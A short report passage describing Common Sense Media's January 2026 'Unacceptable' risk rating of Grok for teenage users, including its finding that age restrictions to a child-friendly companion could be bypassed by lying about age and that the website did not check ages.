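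Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable" on 22 January 2026. For its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), it tested the app, the website and the @grok account with profiles of users aged 13 to 17. The rating covers the product's risk to young people and not how xAI prepares for catastrophic risks, but it bears directly on Barak's worry about companions. Users who said they were under 18 could reach only a child-friendly panda called Good Rudi. But teenagers could get around this restriction on the app by lying about their age, and the website did not check ages.
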